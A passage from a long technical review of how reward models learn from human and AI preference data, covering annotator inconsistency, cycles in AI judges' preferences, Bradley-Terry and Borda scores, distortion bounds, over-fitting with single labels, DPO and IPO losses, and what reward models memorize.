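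AI judges had a similar problem. A language model with a standard judging prompt declared a winner in 73.8% of contested MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%, a slightly better separation. This can matter for models with a deliberate policy on hard cases. The researchers examined the 50 prompts in the WildBench benchmark that their own model predicted would be most divisive. On 21, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's AI judge always preferred the response that complied. When a model asked the user to clarify an unclear prompt, it lost five of six times.

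### The same annotator twice

None of this shows whether an annotator would give the same answer on another day. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels don't reflect a preference. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. People may answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They may also form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

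The researchers looked for inconsistency in AI data by finding pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had rated. The pairs came from PRISM and from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points, which was the case for 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

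Both rates probably include some justified differences. Nearly all of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses, and a person can reasonably give different scores to different responses. In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from 100 people and just seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other.

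The three pairs of PluriHarms prompts with equivalent meanings give a cleaner estimate of inconsistency. About 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points between the two versions, and 16.7% by more than 30. One person gave harm scores of 93 and 12 to two versions of a question about how security professionals reverse-engineer an app. But three pairs are a very small sample of possible wordings.

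Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. The reported average difference across all 683 PRISM pairs is 23.7 points. If only a fifth of the pairs differ by 15 points or more, that fifth would have to differ by at least 58 points on average. For PluriHarms, the breakdown implies about 255 differences of 16 to 30 points among the four unequal pairs alone, which is more than the total of 240 inconsistencies. The broad finding may well hold, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

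The researchers then looked closely at 44 cases in PRISM where the same person had rated the same response, from the same model and to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart. They sorted these by hand:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
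| Problem with the task or attention | 4 | A response that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected these cases for their large differences, so the 57% in the first row is a share of the inconsistencies, not of all ratings. The sorting also depends heavily on interpretation. The researchers classified every inconsistency about generic content as showing no real preference, but content was one of their criteria for classifying the cases. PRISM participants also often rated several responses on the same screen, so a plain greeting could look poor beside a friendlier one and fine beside a broken one, which would be a context effect.

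It is also unclear how many of these differences would change a preference label. An annotator who rates more harshly one day may lower both responses by 30 points and still choose the same winner. But a change of only 2 points could reverse the order of two close responses, and the 15-point threshold would miss it. Rates of inconsistent ratings are therefore a poor guide to how often an annotator would reverse a choice between two responses.

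Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some variation in a person's choices is compatible with random utility. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, they may have a weak preference for A, and training on it can make sense. But they object to treating random scores for a greeting, or judgments that depend on the wording of the question, as weak preferences too.

### Inconsistency and harm ratings

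In PluriHarms, less consistent annotators tended to give lower harm ratings. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between an annotator's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Averaging many labels might partly cancel out random errors, but it may not cancel out a consistent tendency toward lower ratings. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

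The correlation could partly reflect the scale. An annotator who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 has little room to give the same item two ratings 15 points apart, unlike one who uses the middle of the scale. Strict annotators would then look more consistent even if their judgment were no steadier.

If filtering out inconsistent annotators flips a verdict, that doesn't show the new verdict is better. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close votes. And if people with more permissive views look inconsistent, filtering removes their views along with the noise. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so developers couldn't easily screen annotators for consistency in advance.

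Ghafouri and colleagues show that the choice of annotators can change the labels, but they leave open whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. This is the main gap in their argument for anyone concerned with over-fitting, since a reward model trained on the filtered labels could predict new judgments better, worse or about equally well.

### Why the data can't show cycles

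None of these audits reports how often one annotator's choices between model responses form a cycle. To find one, a researcher needs the same person to compare A with B, B with C, and C with A in separate questions. The five datasets don't allow this:

- MultiPref and HelpSteer3-Preference compare two responses to a prompt, so there is no third response to complete a cycle.
- HelpSteer2 and PRISM collect a number for each response, which forces a consistent order.
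- Community Alignment records the best of four responses. The winner beats the other three, but the data doesn't say how those three compare with one another.

The same designs hide majority cycles, because ten people's first choices from a set of four don't show which option would win in each of the six possible pairs.

Even the right design would need repeated judgments, because noise alone can produce cycles. Someone who chooses at random in all three comparisons produces a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. Someone whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly can also produce cycles. If they choose A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three and A over C 80% of the time, about 18% of single passes through the three pairs will be cycles. A count of cycles is therefore evidence against a single score only if it exceeds what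 ordinary noise would produce.

### Cycles among AI judges

AI judges can compare every pair cheaply, and researchers have measured how often their preferences are cyclic (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had three models compare long answers to questions and took the majority of each model's three verdicts on each pair. GPT-4o's preferences were cyclic in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5's in 15.3%. The paper gives no matching rate for the dataset's 1.3 million human preferences. Most of these come from vote totals on Reddit and Stack Exchange, which rank comments and so can't form cycles.

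*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found inconsistent triples for about 4% to 8% of instructions with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and 21% to 23% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, not far below the 25% that guessing would give. GPT-4 Turbo was least consistent when the three models it compared were similar in quality. Part of the inconsistency came from position bias, meaning that the order of the responses affected the verdict, even though the researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Averaging win rates mostly removed the cycles, and the average win rates across 20 models contained none.

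AI judges can also reverse their ranking of two responses when a third response changes. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 judges in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* and found intransitive preferences in 7.6% to 10.8% of samples. They then asked the judges to rank responses A and B alongside either C or D. Swapping C for D reversed the order of A and B in 7.1% to 10.5% of samples when the third response came last, and in 13.5% to 17.0% when it came first.

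These rates come from particular AI judges, most of them now old, and are not direct evidence about human annotators. A language model reads both responses as one piece of text and can be sensitive to their order in ways that people aren't. Human judgments have other problems, because people get tired and skim long answers.

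## What one reward score learns from annotators who disagree

A reward model has to give each response a single score, however much annotators disagree. If developers had unlimited judgments of every pair of responses, preference over-fitting couldn't happen, because there would be no accidents of sampling left to learn. Any error that a better model could avoid would be misspecification.

### Average win rates

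With unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their average win rate, which is how often annotators prefer a response to another one picked at random. This rate is also called the Borda score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the result for reward models. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the key equation to Zermelo's much earlier work on ranking.

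The proof is short. Training changes each score until the loss stops falling. For a response y, the slope of the loss is proportional to the average win rate that the model predicts for y minus the actual one. At the best fit the slope is zero, so for every response

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z)

where z is a randomly picked opponent. The left side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. The model has to match each response's average, but it can be wrong about every individual pair.

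The theorem has two conditions besides unlimited data. It must be possible for each response to have any score, and the developers must pick the two responses in a comparison independently from the same distribution. Responses that come up more often count for more in the average.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 0.60. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 0.70. C's average is 0.20. The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

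| Comparison | Actual | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 42% |
| A beats C | 60% | 78% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

Most annotators rank A first, so A beats both alternatives, but B gets the highest score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an equivalent example with five people's favorite colors and calls the outcome counterintuitive.

A developer might reasonably want B ranked first as a compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favors broadly acceptable responses, and they mention the classic criticism that it rewards bland responses over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. But even if the developer wants the compromise, the prediction that B usually beats A is still false.

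Training the policy can turn this small error into a large one. B's reward is only 0.31 higher than A's, but the best policy weights responses by exp(r/β), so with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, B becomes about 21 times more likely relative to A than it was before training.

The majority could also put A first by lying. If the 60% reported the ranking A-C-B, B's average win rate would fall to 0.40 and A would come first with 0.60. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators in general can have a reason to misreport their preferences.

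The theorem applies no matter why choices differ. It covers one person whose ranking changes from day to day and annotators who follow different instructions. For example, Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness. A reward model trained on both sets averages over the instructions as well as the people.

### Which responses and pairs the developers collect

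B's lead in the example depends entirely on how often C is sampled, even though nobody ranks C first. If a response compared with itself counts as a tie, A does 10 percentage points better than B against A or B, but 40 points worse against C. A therefore gets the top score if C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses, and B gets it if C makes up more.

Near-copies can have the same effect. Suppose the developers add three lightly reworded versions of B, which annotators treat as equal to B. C is now one response in six, so A takes the top place from B, although no annotator has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues expect near-copies to be common because language models often write the same answer in slightly different words.

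Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard fit is sensitive to near-copies and proposed a weighted version. Each response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the pool. Near-copies divide a region between them, so adding another barely changes the scores, provided that preferences vary smoothly across the space. In a test on answers to one prompt, with language models as the annotators, extra copies changed the standard scores much more than the weighted ones.

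The weighted method needs a measure of distance between responses, and the choice of measure can affect the result as much as the copies did. In the example, A still wins if C's region covers less than a fifth of the space. Weighting makes the result independent of how many copies the developers sampled, but someone still has to decide how much C should count.

The choice of pairs matters too. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes this point with Condorcet's three groups, whose combined votes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A by two to one. If the developers leave out one pair, the missing pair determines the ranking:

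| Pairs collected | Learned ranking | Prediction for the missing pair | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B and B-C | A, B, C | A beats C 80% | 33% |
| B-C and C-A | B, C, A | B beats A 80% | 33% |
| C-A and A-B | C, A, B | C beats B 80% | 33% |

Any of the three can come first, and in each case the model fits the collected pairs perfectly. Testing it on new judgments of the same pairs therefore wouldn't reveal a problem. The developers would have to test the model on the pair they left out.

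### How likely majority cycles are

Liu and colleagues proved that majority cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, and their assumptions affect what the result means for reward models. They consider at least three annotators, who each rank all n responses. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. With three annotators and three responses, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or 5.6%. With more responses, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

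1 − c₁ e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of avoiding a cycle therefore shrinks exponentially.

A second version allows some responses to be better than others. Each response has a weight, and an annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. A bound of the same form holds if the weights are between two fixed limits, but its constants now depend on the number of annotators.

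However, a single score describes both of these populations perfectly. If every ranking is equally likely, each pair splits 50-50, so giving every response the same score fits. In the second version, the chance that an annotator ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The cycles arise because a few annotators are a noisy sample of the population, and some of the many responses are nearly tied. If the weights differ, the cycles would disappear from any fixed set of responses given enough annotators.

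So the theorem is relevant if the developers want to match the majorities of a particular small panel, but it is weak evidence of misspecification if the panel represents a larger population. Cycles that would persist with unlimited data must have another cause, such as groups with systematically different tastes.

Counting majority cycles is also a poor way to measure how badly a single score fits. The 60/40 population has no cycle, since A beats both rivals and B beats C, but the average loss of its best Bradley-Terry fit is 0.11 above the lowest possible. For Condorcet's three groups, which do have a cycle, the gap is only 0.057.

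Liu and colleagues show that any set of responses with a majority cycle contains a cycle of three responses, so researchers can find out whether a cycle exists by checking every triple.

### The cost to the average user

A comparison shows which response someone prefers but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of the users prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A reward model trained on the users' choices steers the chatbot away from the subject, which helps most users slightly and harms a minority badly.

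Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how large this kind of loss can be. They define distortion as the highest average utility that any policy could achieve divided by the average utility that the trained policy achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that users get half of what they could have had. They assume that every user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model:

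P(x beats y) = σ(k(u(x) − u(y)))

A larger k means more consistent choices. At k = 4.6, an annotator picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time.

Suppose 19% of users value response A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. With k = 4.6, the first group picks A 99% of the time and the second picks it 39% of the time, so A wins only about half of all comparisons even though its average utility is 0.19 and B's is 0.08. The S-shaped curve causes this mismatch, because a utility gap ten times larger moves the choice probability only about four times as far from 50%.

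Gölz and colleagues used a similar construction to show that some loss is unavoidable. If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

This is about 2.34 at k = 4.6. Nash learning, which trains a policy on pairwise win rates without a reward score, achieves that guarantee. For a policy that picks the response with the highest Bradley-Terry score, the upper bound is the square of the same expression, or about 5.5. The true worst case for Bradley-Terry is between about 2.34 and 5.5.

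The KL penalty can make the distortion much worse. Suppose most comparisons involve a response C that the starting policy almost never writes. The scores of A and B then depend mainly on how often annotators prefer each to C. The penalty stops the policy from writing C often, so in practice it has to choose between A and B, and the scores may rank those two in the wrong order. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can grow exponentially with k in such cases. If the developers don't pick the two responses in each pair independently, the distortion has no upper bound.

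In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the compared responses and the starting policy. They analyze a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards. When the compared responses come from the starting policy, the distortion grows only in proportion to k, which is the best possible rate up to a constant. With a mismatch, it also grows with the logarithm of how much more or less common a response can be in the comparisons than in the policy's output.

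This reply is reassuring for developers who sample both responses from the model they are about to train, but less so for those who reuse public data. PRISM's responses come from many models, and Community Alignment asked for a wider range of values than a model would normally express.

These are worst cases, and measured losses can be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one comparison per person for training. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst. A method that could treat groups differently reduced this to 1.08. But choosing among four coffees is far simpler than answering open-ended prompts. The researchers could also measure the loss only because they had ratings as well as choices.

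### When each comparison has one label

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that reward models follow majority preferences more closely than the Borda theorem suggests, because developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. If every pair of responses to a prompt gets exactly one label, each recorded win rate is 0 or 1, so ranking by average win rate means ranking by number of wins. A response that beats all the others therefore gets the top score, and if the labels form a complete ranking, the scores reproduce it.

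The proof is sound, but each "majority" in it is one person. If a different random annotator from the 60/40 population labels each pair, A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, and B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and all three responses get the same score. The reward always follows the recorded labels, but it ranks A, the population's majority favorite, first only 36% of the time.

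The result improves if one annotator labels all three pairs, since A then comes first 60% of the time. This is closer to the practice Xiao and colleagues cite, in which annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt. But the scores for a prompt then reproduce a single annotator's ranking.

Xiao and colleagues call the good behavior of current methods "largely incidental" because it is a side effect of saving money on labels. When a comparison has several labels, they propose training on the majority choice. This ranks responses by how many majority contests they win (the Copeland rule) and would put A first in the 60/40 example. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers already reduce their labels to majority votes.

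Majority voting gives a 51-49 split and a unanimous vote the same hard label. A reward model trained on these labels can rank the responses correctly and still be far too confident about close pairs.

### One network for every response

The Borda problem seems to disappear in the many datasets that have only two responses per prompt. Each response then has one opponent, so its average win rate is its win rate against that opponent. If scores could be chosen freely, they would match the annotators' split exactly. For example, two responses that divided annotators evenly would get equal scores.

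In the audit of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, however, reward models produced similar score gaps for pairs annotators disagreed on and pairs they agreed on. This may be partly because each pair had only a few labels. Another possible reason is that one network scores every response to every prompt, so it can't set each score independently. If it learns that annotators usually like bullet points, it may raise the scores of bulleted answers even where annotators disagree about them.

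Kinds of responses can therefore take the place of A, B and C across thousands of prompts. A single label on each of many similar prompts works much like many labels on one prompt, which probably restores some of the averaging that Xiao and colleagues' assumption removes. The Borda theorem doesn't prove this, because it requires that each response's score can be set independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features can't implement Borda in general.

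Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a reward can even score one response below another when every annotator prefers the first. The same weights apply to all the comparisons. If the two responses differ only slightly, and in a feature that matters more in other comparisons, those comparisons can determine the feature's weight and reverse the pair's ranking. This couldn't happen if each response's score could be set freely, as long as every annotator has a consistent ranking. The proof doesn't show how often reversals occur.

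Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that using a richer set of features to solve this problem has a drawback. They split the avoidable loss into two parts, based on the network's representation of a response, which is the list of numbers it uses to calculate the score. The first part comes from different responses that have the same representation. The second comes from preferences that no score could match even if the representation were perfect.

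Condorcet's three groups show both parts. If the representation treats A and C as identical, they get the same score, so the model predicts a 50% chance that C beats A, although C wins two-thirds of the time. If the representation can tell all three apart, the scores still can't fit the cycle. For any set of scores, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, but in this population they add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08.

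Dong and colleagues proved lower bounds for the two parts of the loss that move in opposite directions as the representation gets richer. They then fitted rewards to synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot answers. As the size of the representation increased, the first part of the loss fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size.

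With unlimited data, a larger representation can't make the best possible fit worse if it keeps all the information in the smaller one, as the theorem assumes. The layer that calculates the score could ignore the additions. In the Condorcet example, the total avoidable loss is 0.057 with either representation, so telling A and C apart only moves the loss from the first part to the second. If the total rises in an experiment, the likely causes are imperfect fitting or limited data.

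The split still helps developers decide what to improve. If most of the avoidable loss comes from responses that the network can't tell apart, a better network should help. If it comes from preferences that no single score can match, they need a different model of choice.

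## Over-fitting when each comparison has few labels

Real preference datasets have few judgments per pair, and most have only one. These labels can easily misrepresent how annotators are divided, but a flexible model can still fit them almost perfectly.

### One label and an unlimited lead

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B. A's score should then exceed B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The developers ask only one annotator, who picks A. If A's score exceeds B's by d, the loss on that label is log(1 + e^(−d)). This loss always falls as d increases, so no finite d minimizes it. If the model can change these two scores without affecting any others, training keeps increasing d.

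| A's lead | Loss on the one label | Average loss on new judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.41 | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.927 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 2.007 |

This is preference over-fitting in the strict sense, since the training loss falls toward zero while the loss on new judgments rises. The loss on new judgments is higher still if the one annotator picked B, which happens 40% of the time. A lead of 5 for B gives an average loss of 3.007 on those judgments.

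Even the best use of one label wouldn't recover the 0.41. If every pair splits 60-40 in one direction or the other, a second annotator agrees with the first only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Without other information, the best lead to give the recorded winner is therefore ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.08.

Taking a majority vote of three annotators doesn't help much. The majority picks B with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or 35%, and the resulting hard label is as certain as before. With 11 annotators, the majority picks B 25% of the time. With thousands, it would almost always pick A, but the hard label would still push A's lead up without limit, because it leaves out the share of votes, which is needed to determine how large the lead should be.

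### Ways to limit the lead

A soft label keeps that share, so the best lead is the log-odds of the recorded votes. Training on every annotator's label separately gives the same result, because the average of the separate losses is the soft-label loss. But three annotators will agree unanimously on a 60-40 pair 28% of the time, and the soft label is then as extreme as a hard one. A simple remedy is to add one imaginary vote for each response:

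| Votes for A | Probability | Lead from the majority | Lead from the soft label | Lead with two added votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 21.6% | A, unlimited | A, unlimited | A, 1.39 |
| 2 of 3 | 43.2% | A, unlimited | A, 0.69 | A, 0.41 |
| 1 of 3 | 28.8% | B, unlimited | B, 0.69 | B, 0.41 |
| 0 of 3 | 6.4% | B, unlimited | B, unlimited | B, 1.39 |

Regularization adds a penalty for large scores or large leads. With one label for A and a penalty of d²/2, the best lead is 0.40, which is almost exactly right if 60% of annotators prefer A. But the best lead would also be 0.40 if 95% preferred A, when the correct lead is 2.94. One label isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the penalty makes the model less confident in both. More labels can outweigh the penalty, and a hundred labels for A would raise the lead to about 3.4.

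Early stopping works because large leads take a long time to build. The slope of the loss shrinks as the lead grows, so reaching a lead of d takes training time proportional to d + e^d − 1. Reaching a lead of 5 therefore takes about 170 times as long as reaching 0.41. This helps explain why, as Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022, a reward model's held-out loss can start to rise after one pass through the data.

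Label smoothing replaces the certain label with a probability of 1 − ε. This is the same as adding εd to the loss, and it caps the lead at ln((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.2 when ε is 0.1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a different correction, called robust DPO, as a way to stop a model over-fitting to noisy labels. It assumes that a known share ε of the labels are flipped at random, and uses the loss

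[(1 − ε) × L(chosen, rejected) − ε × L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

where L is the ordinary DPO loss. With the Bradley-Terry formula, this simplifies to log(1 + e^(−d)) − εd/(1 − 2ε). Label smoothing adds a multiple of d, but this correction subtracts one, so it rewards large leads even more than the ordinary loss does. The correction is right on average over many labels if the flips really are random. For one pair with one label, it makes the unlimited lead worse.

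### Certain labels and the KL penalty

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that an unlimited lead also affects the policy. The best policy weights responses by exp(r/β), so an infinite lead for A makes B's probability zero however large β is, and the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the starting model. They note that a true preference of 80% can easily look certain in a small sample. It always looks certain with a single label, and three annotators would all pick the favorite about half the time.

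Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues traced the problem to log-odds. When Bradley-Terry holds, RLHF and DPO in effect maximize the log-odds of winning. These rise by 0.04 when a win rate goes from 50% to 51%, but by 0.70 when it goes from 98% to 99%. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the win rate itself, minus the KL penalty. For one comparison, the loss is proportional to

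(h − 1/(2β))²

where h = log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)). DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, but IPO's is lowest at a finite target. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits this squared loss with keeping the policy close to its starting point.

The two losses give these results if the policy starts out equally likely to write A or B:

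| Method and data | Chance of A, β = 0.1 | Chance of A, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one label for A | 100% | 100% |
| DPO, many labels split 60-40 | 98% | 60% |
| IPO, one label for A | 99% | 62% |
| IPO, many labels split 60-40 | 73% | 52% |

IPO restores β's influence, but one label is still less informative than many. After a single label, its target for h is five times what the 60-40 split would justify, and with a weak penalty this still leads to near-certainty.

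Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested both methods on problems with three or four possible responses and no language model. When one response won all its comparisons, DPO converged on it at every penalty strength they tried. DPO also gave almost no probability to a response that never won. They expect such responses to be common because many responses appear only once. They suggested that a separate reward model may reduce the problem, since reward models rarely produce the extreme scores needed to perfectly fit labels that always favor one response.

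Later work found other problems that IPO doesn't fix. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that training on HH-RLHF with either DPO or IPO made models significantly worse on commonsense and mathematics benchmarks, though the dataset has little to do with those subjects. IPO's loss only involves the responses in the comparisons, so it doesn't directly prevent changes elsewhere. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) explains that IPO averages each response's win rate over a distribution of opponents, so it still depends on which responses the developers sample.

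*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that DPO needs a large β to avoid over-fitting, and that a large β limits how much it learns from the data. It proposes a different penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence, which it claims avoids over-optimization at smaller β. The paper also constructs an example in which DPO makes every response in the data less likely, including the preferred ones. This can happen because the loss depends on the difference between two responses, so both probabilities can fall while the gap grows.

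### Smoothing labels during training

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao show how one comparison can spoil a ranking. In their example, response A has a true score of 1, while B and C have 0. The dataset has 1,000 comparisons of A with B but only one of A with C. There is a 27% chance that C wins that comparison. If it does, training to convergence pushes C's reward infinitely far above A's, and a policy that maximizes this reward produces C. The other 1,000 comparisons can't correct the error because none of them includes C.

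Early stopping would help here. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that after one training step from equal scores, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. A has about 731 wins and 269 losses against B, so its score is far above C's even if C won. However, the scores then depend on how often a response appears as well as how good it is.

Their own method updates the labels along with the model. After each pass through the data, each label moves part of the way toward the model's current prediction:

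new label = (1 − γ) × old label + γ × predicted probability

When a pair has many comparisons, its scores settle near the true split before the labels have changed much. With only one comparison, the label moves toward 50% before the scores have moved far, so the gap between them stays small. Training still has to stop before it reaches the only stable end state for any pair, which is equal scores and a label of 50%.

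Zhu, Jordan and Jiao tested this on HH-RLHF, replacing the human labels with ones generated by a 6-billion-parameter reward model. With ordinary training, smaller reward models began to over-fit after one or two passes, while with smoothed labels their held-out loss kept falling. Policies trained on the ordinary rewards over-optimized within a few thousand steps, but those trained on the smoothed rewards kept improving. The replacement labels included random Bradley-Terry noise, but all came from one underlying score. The researchers attribute both problems to variance in the labels and say that bias may also contribute. If a reward model already overrates long answers, its predictions could overwrite correct labels that favor short ones.

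Other methods also try to find and correct suspicious labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the weakest estimated preferences made a reward model perform worse on its test set, and that flipping labels it identified as wrong improved validation performance. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates how likely each label is to be flipped. In a test where 20% of the labels were deliberately flipped, the average estimate was 47% for the flipped labels and 20% for the rest. A randomly chosen flipped label had a higher estimate than an unflipped one about 73% of the time, so a strict filter would also remove many correct labels.

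### What reward models memorize

Because one network scores every response, it may memorize some labels and predict others from general patterns. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured which labels reward models memorize. They trained models based on Llama 3.2 1B, using 57,900 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from an English-language part of Community Alignment.

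For each dataset, they trained the same model on 25 different subsets. Every pair appeared in 20 of them and was held out of the other five. The researchers then compared the average probability that the models gave to the recorded choice in each case:

memorization = probability when trained on the pair − probability when the pair was held out

If the models assign a choice 95% probability when it is in the training data and 55% when it isn't, its memorization score is 0.40. Verhoeven and colleagues split the data by annotator, so when they held out a pair, they also held out that annotator's other judgments. Otherwise a model could have learned an annotator's tastes from their other labels.

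Most pairs had high probabilities in both cases, and strong memorization was rare. To find out what predicted memorization, the researchers measured 84 features of each response, such as its length, its tone and whether it complied with the request. They added information about the annotators and the models that wrote the responses, then trained a small network to predict memorization from the differences between the two responses. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorization in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment.

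In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which models had written the two responses. The reward models had learned to favor the style of models that annotators usually preferred. When a response from a usually unpopular model won, the reward models often predicted the wrong winner unless they had trained on that pair. This shortcut can work well within a dataset but fail on responses from a new model.

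In Community Alignment, all the responses to a prompt come from one model, so this shortcut wasn't available. There, the reward models did much worse on held-out choices by people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these annotators' English or in the topics they discussed. But nearly all these annotators came from a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. The models may therefore have memorized something about how the data was collected, although a real difference in taste between the groups could also explain the result.

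The models used length as another shortcut. On held-out pairs, they tended to favor longer and more complex responses even when the annotator had picked the simpler one. They memorized many of these exceptions. In PRISM, the chosen response in the most memorized pairs was often brief, sometimes a single word. The models also predicted well when annotators chose compliant responses, but had to memorize the cases where annotators chose refusals.

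Most surprisingly, Verhoeven and colleagues found that when annotators preferred the winner more strongly, the models were much more accurate on training pairs, but their accuracy on held-out pairs changed little. They conclude that reward models waste capacity by memorizing easy pairs, when they should learn general rules for those and memorize the difficult ones.

This complicates the idea that reward models mainly memorize contested labels. The Bradley-Terry loss has the largest gradient on choices that the model predicts badly, so it should favor memorizing unusual judgments. The exceptions to length and model style fit that account, but the high-margin pairs don't seem to. In PRISM, the preferred response on controversial political topics depends on the user's views. Pairs on these topics mostly had middling probabilities whether or not the model had trained on them, so the models hadn't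 memorized these disagreements very strongly.

One possible explanation is that a high margin doesn't make a pair easy. In PRISM the margin comes from one person's ratings, and another annotator could prefer the other response just as strongly. If high-margin pairs were easy, the models should also have done better on held-out high-margin pairs. The training loss also used PRISM's margins directly, which could have made the models fit high-margin pairs more closely. But neither point fully explains the result, because Verhoeven and colleagues found a similar pattern in Community Alignment, where they estimated margins from other people's judgments and didn't use them in the loss.

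The measure also affects which pairs appear memorized. If a model would give the labeled choice a 95% probability without training on that pair, memorization can add at most 5 percentage points, even if training raises the lead from 3 to 10. The measure can therefore miss large increases in confidence on pairs that the model already predicts correctly. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* offers some indirect support for concern about these pairs. It reports that when a model was trained only on the strongest preferences, its training loss quickly fell to zero and it learned surface patterns.

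The study is careful, but each held-out estimate uses only five models. The results about features are associations, so they don't show what caused the memorization. A smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

### Estimated error rates

It would be useful to know how many labels in public datasets are wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated this with Cleanlab, a tool that uses a model's predictions to flag labels that are likely to be errors:

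| Dataset | Who judged | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
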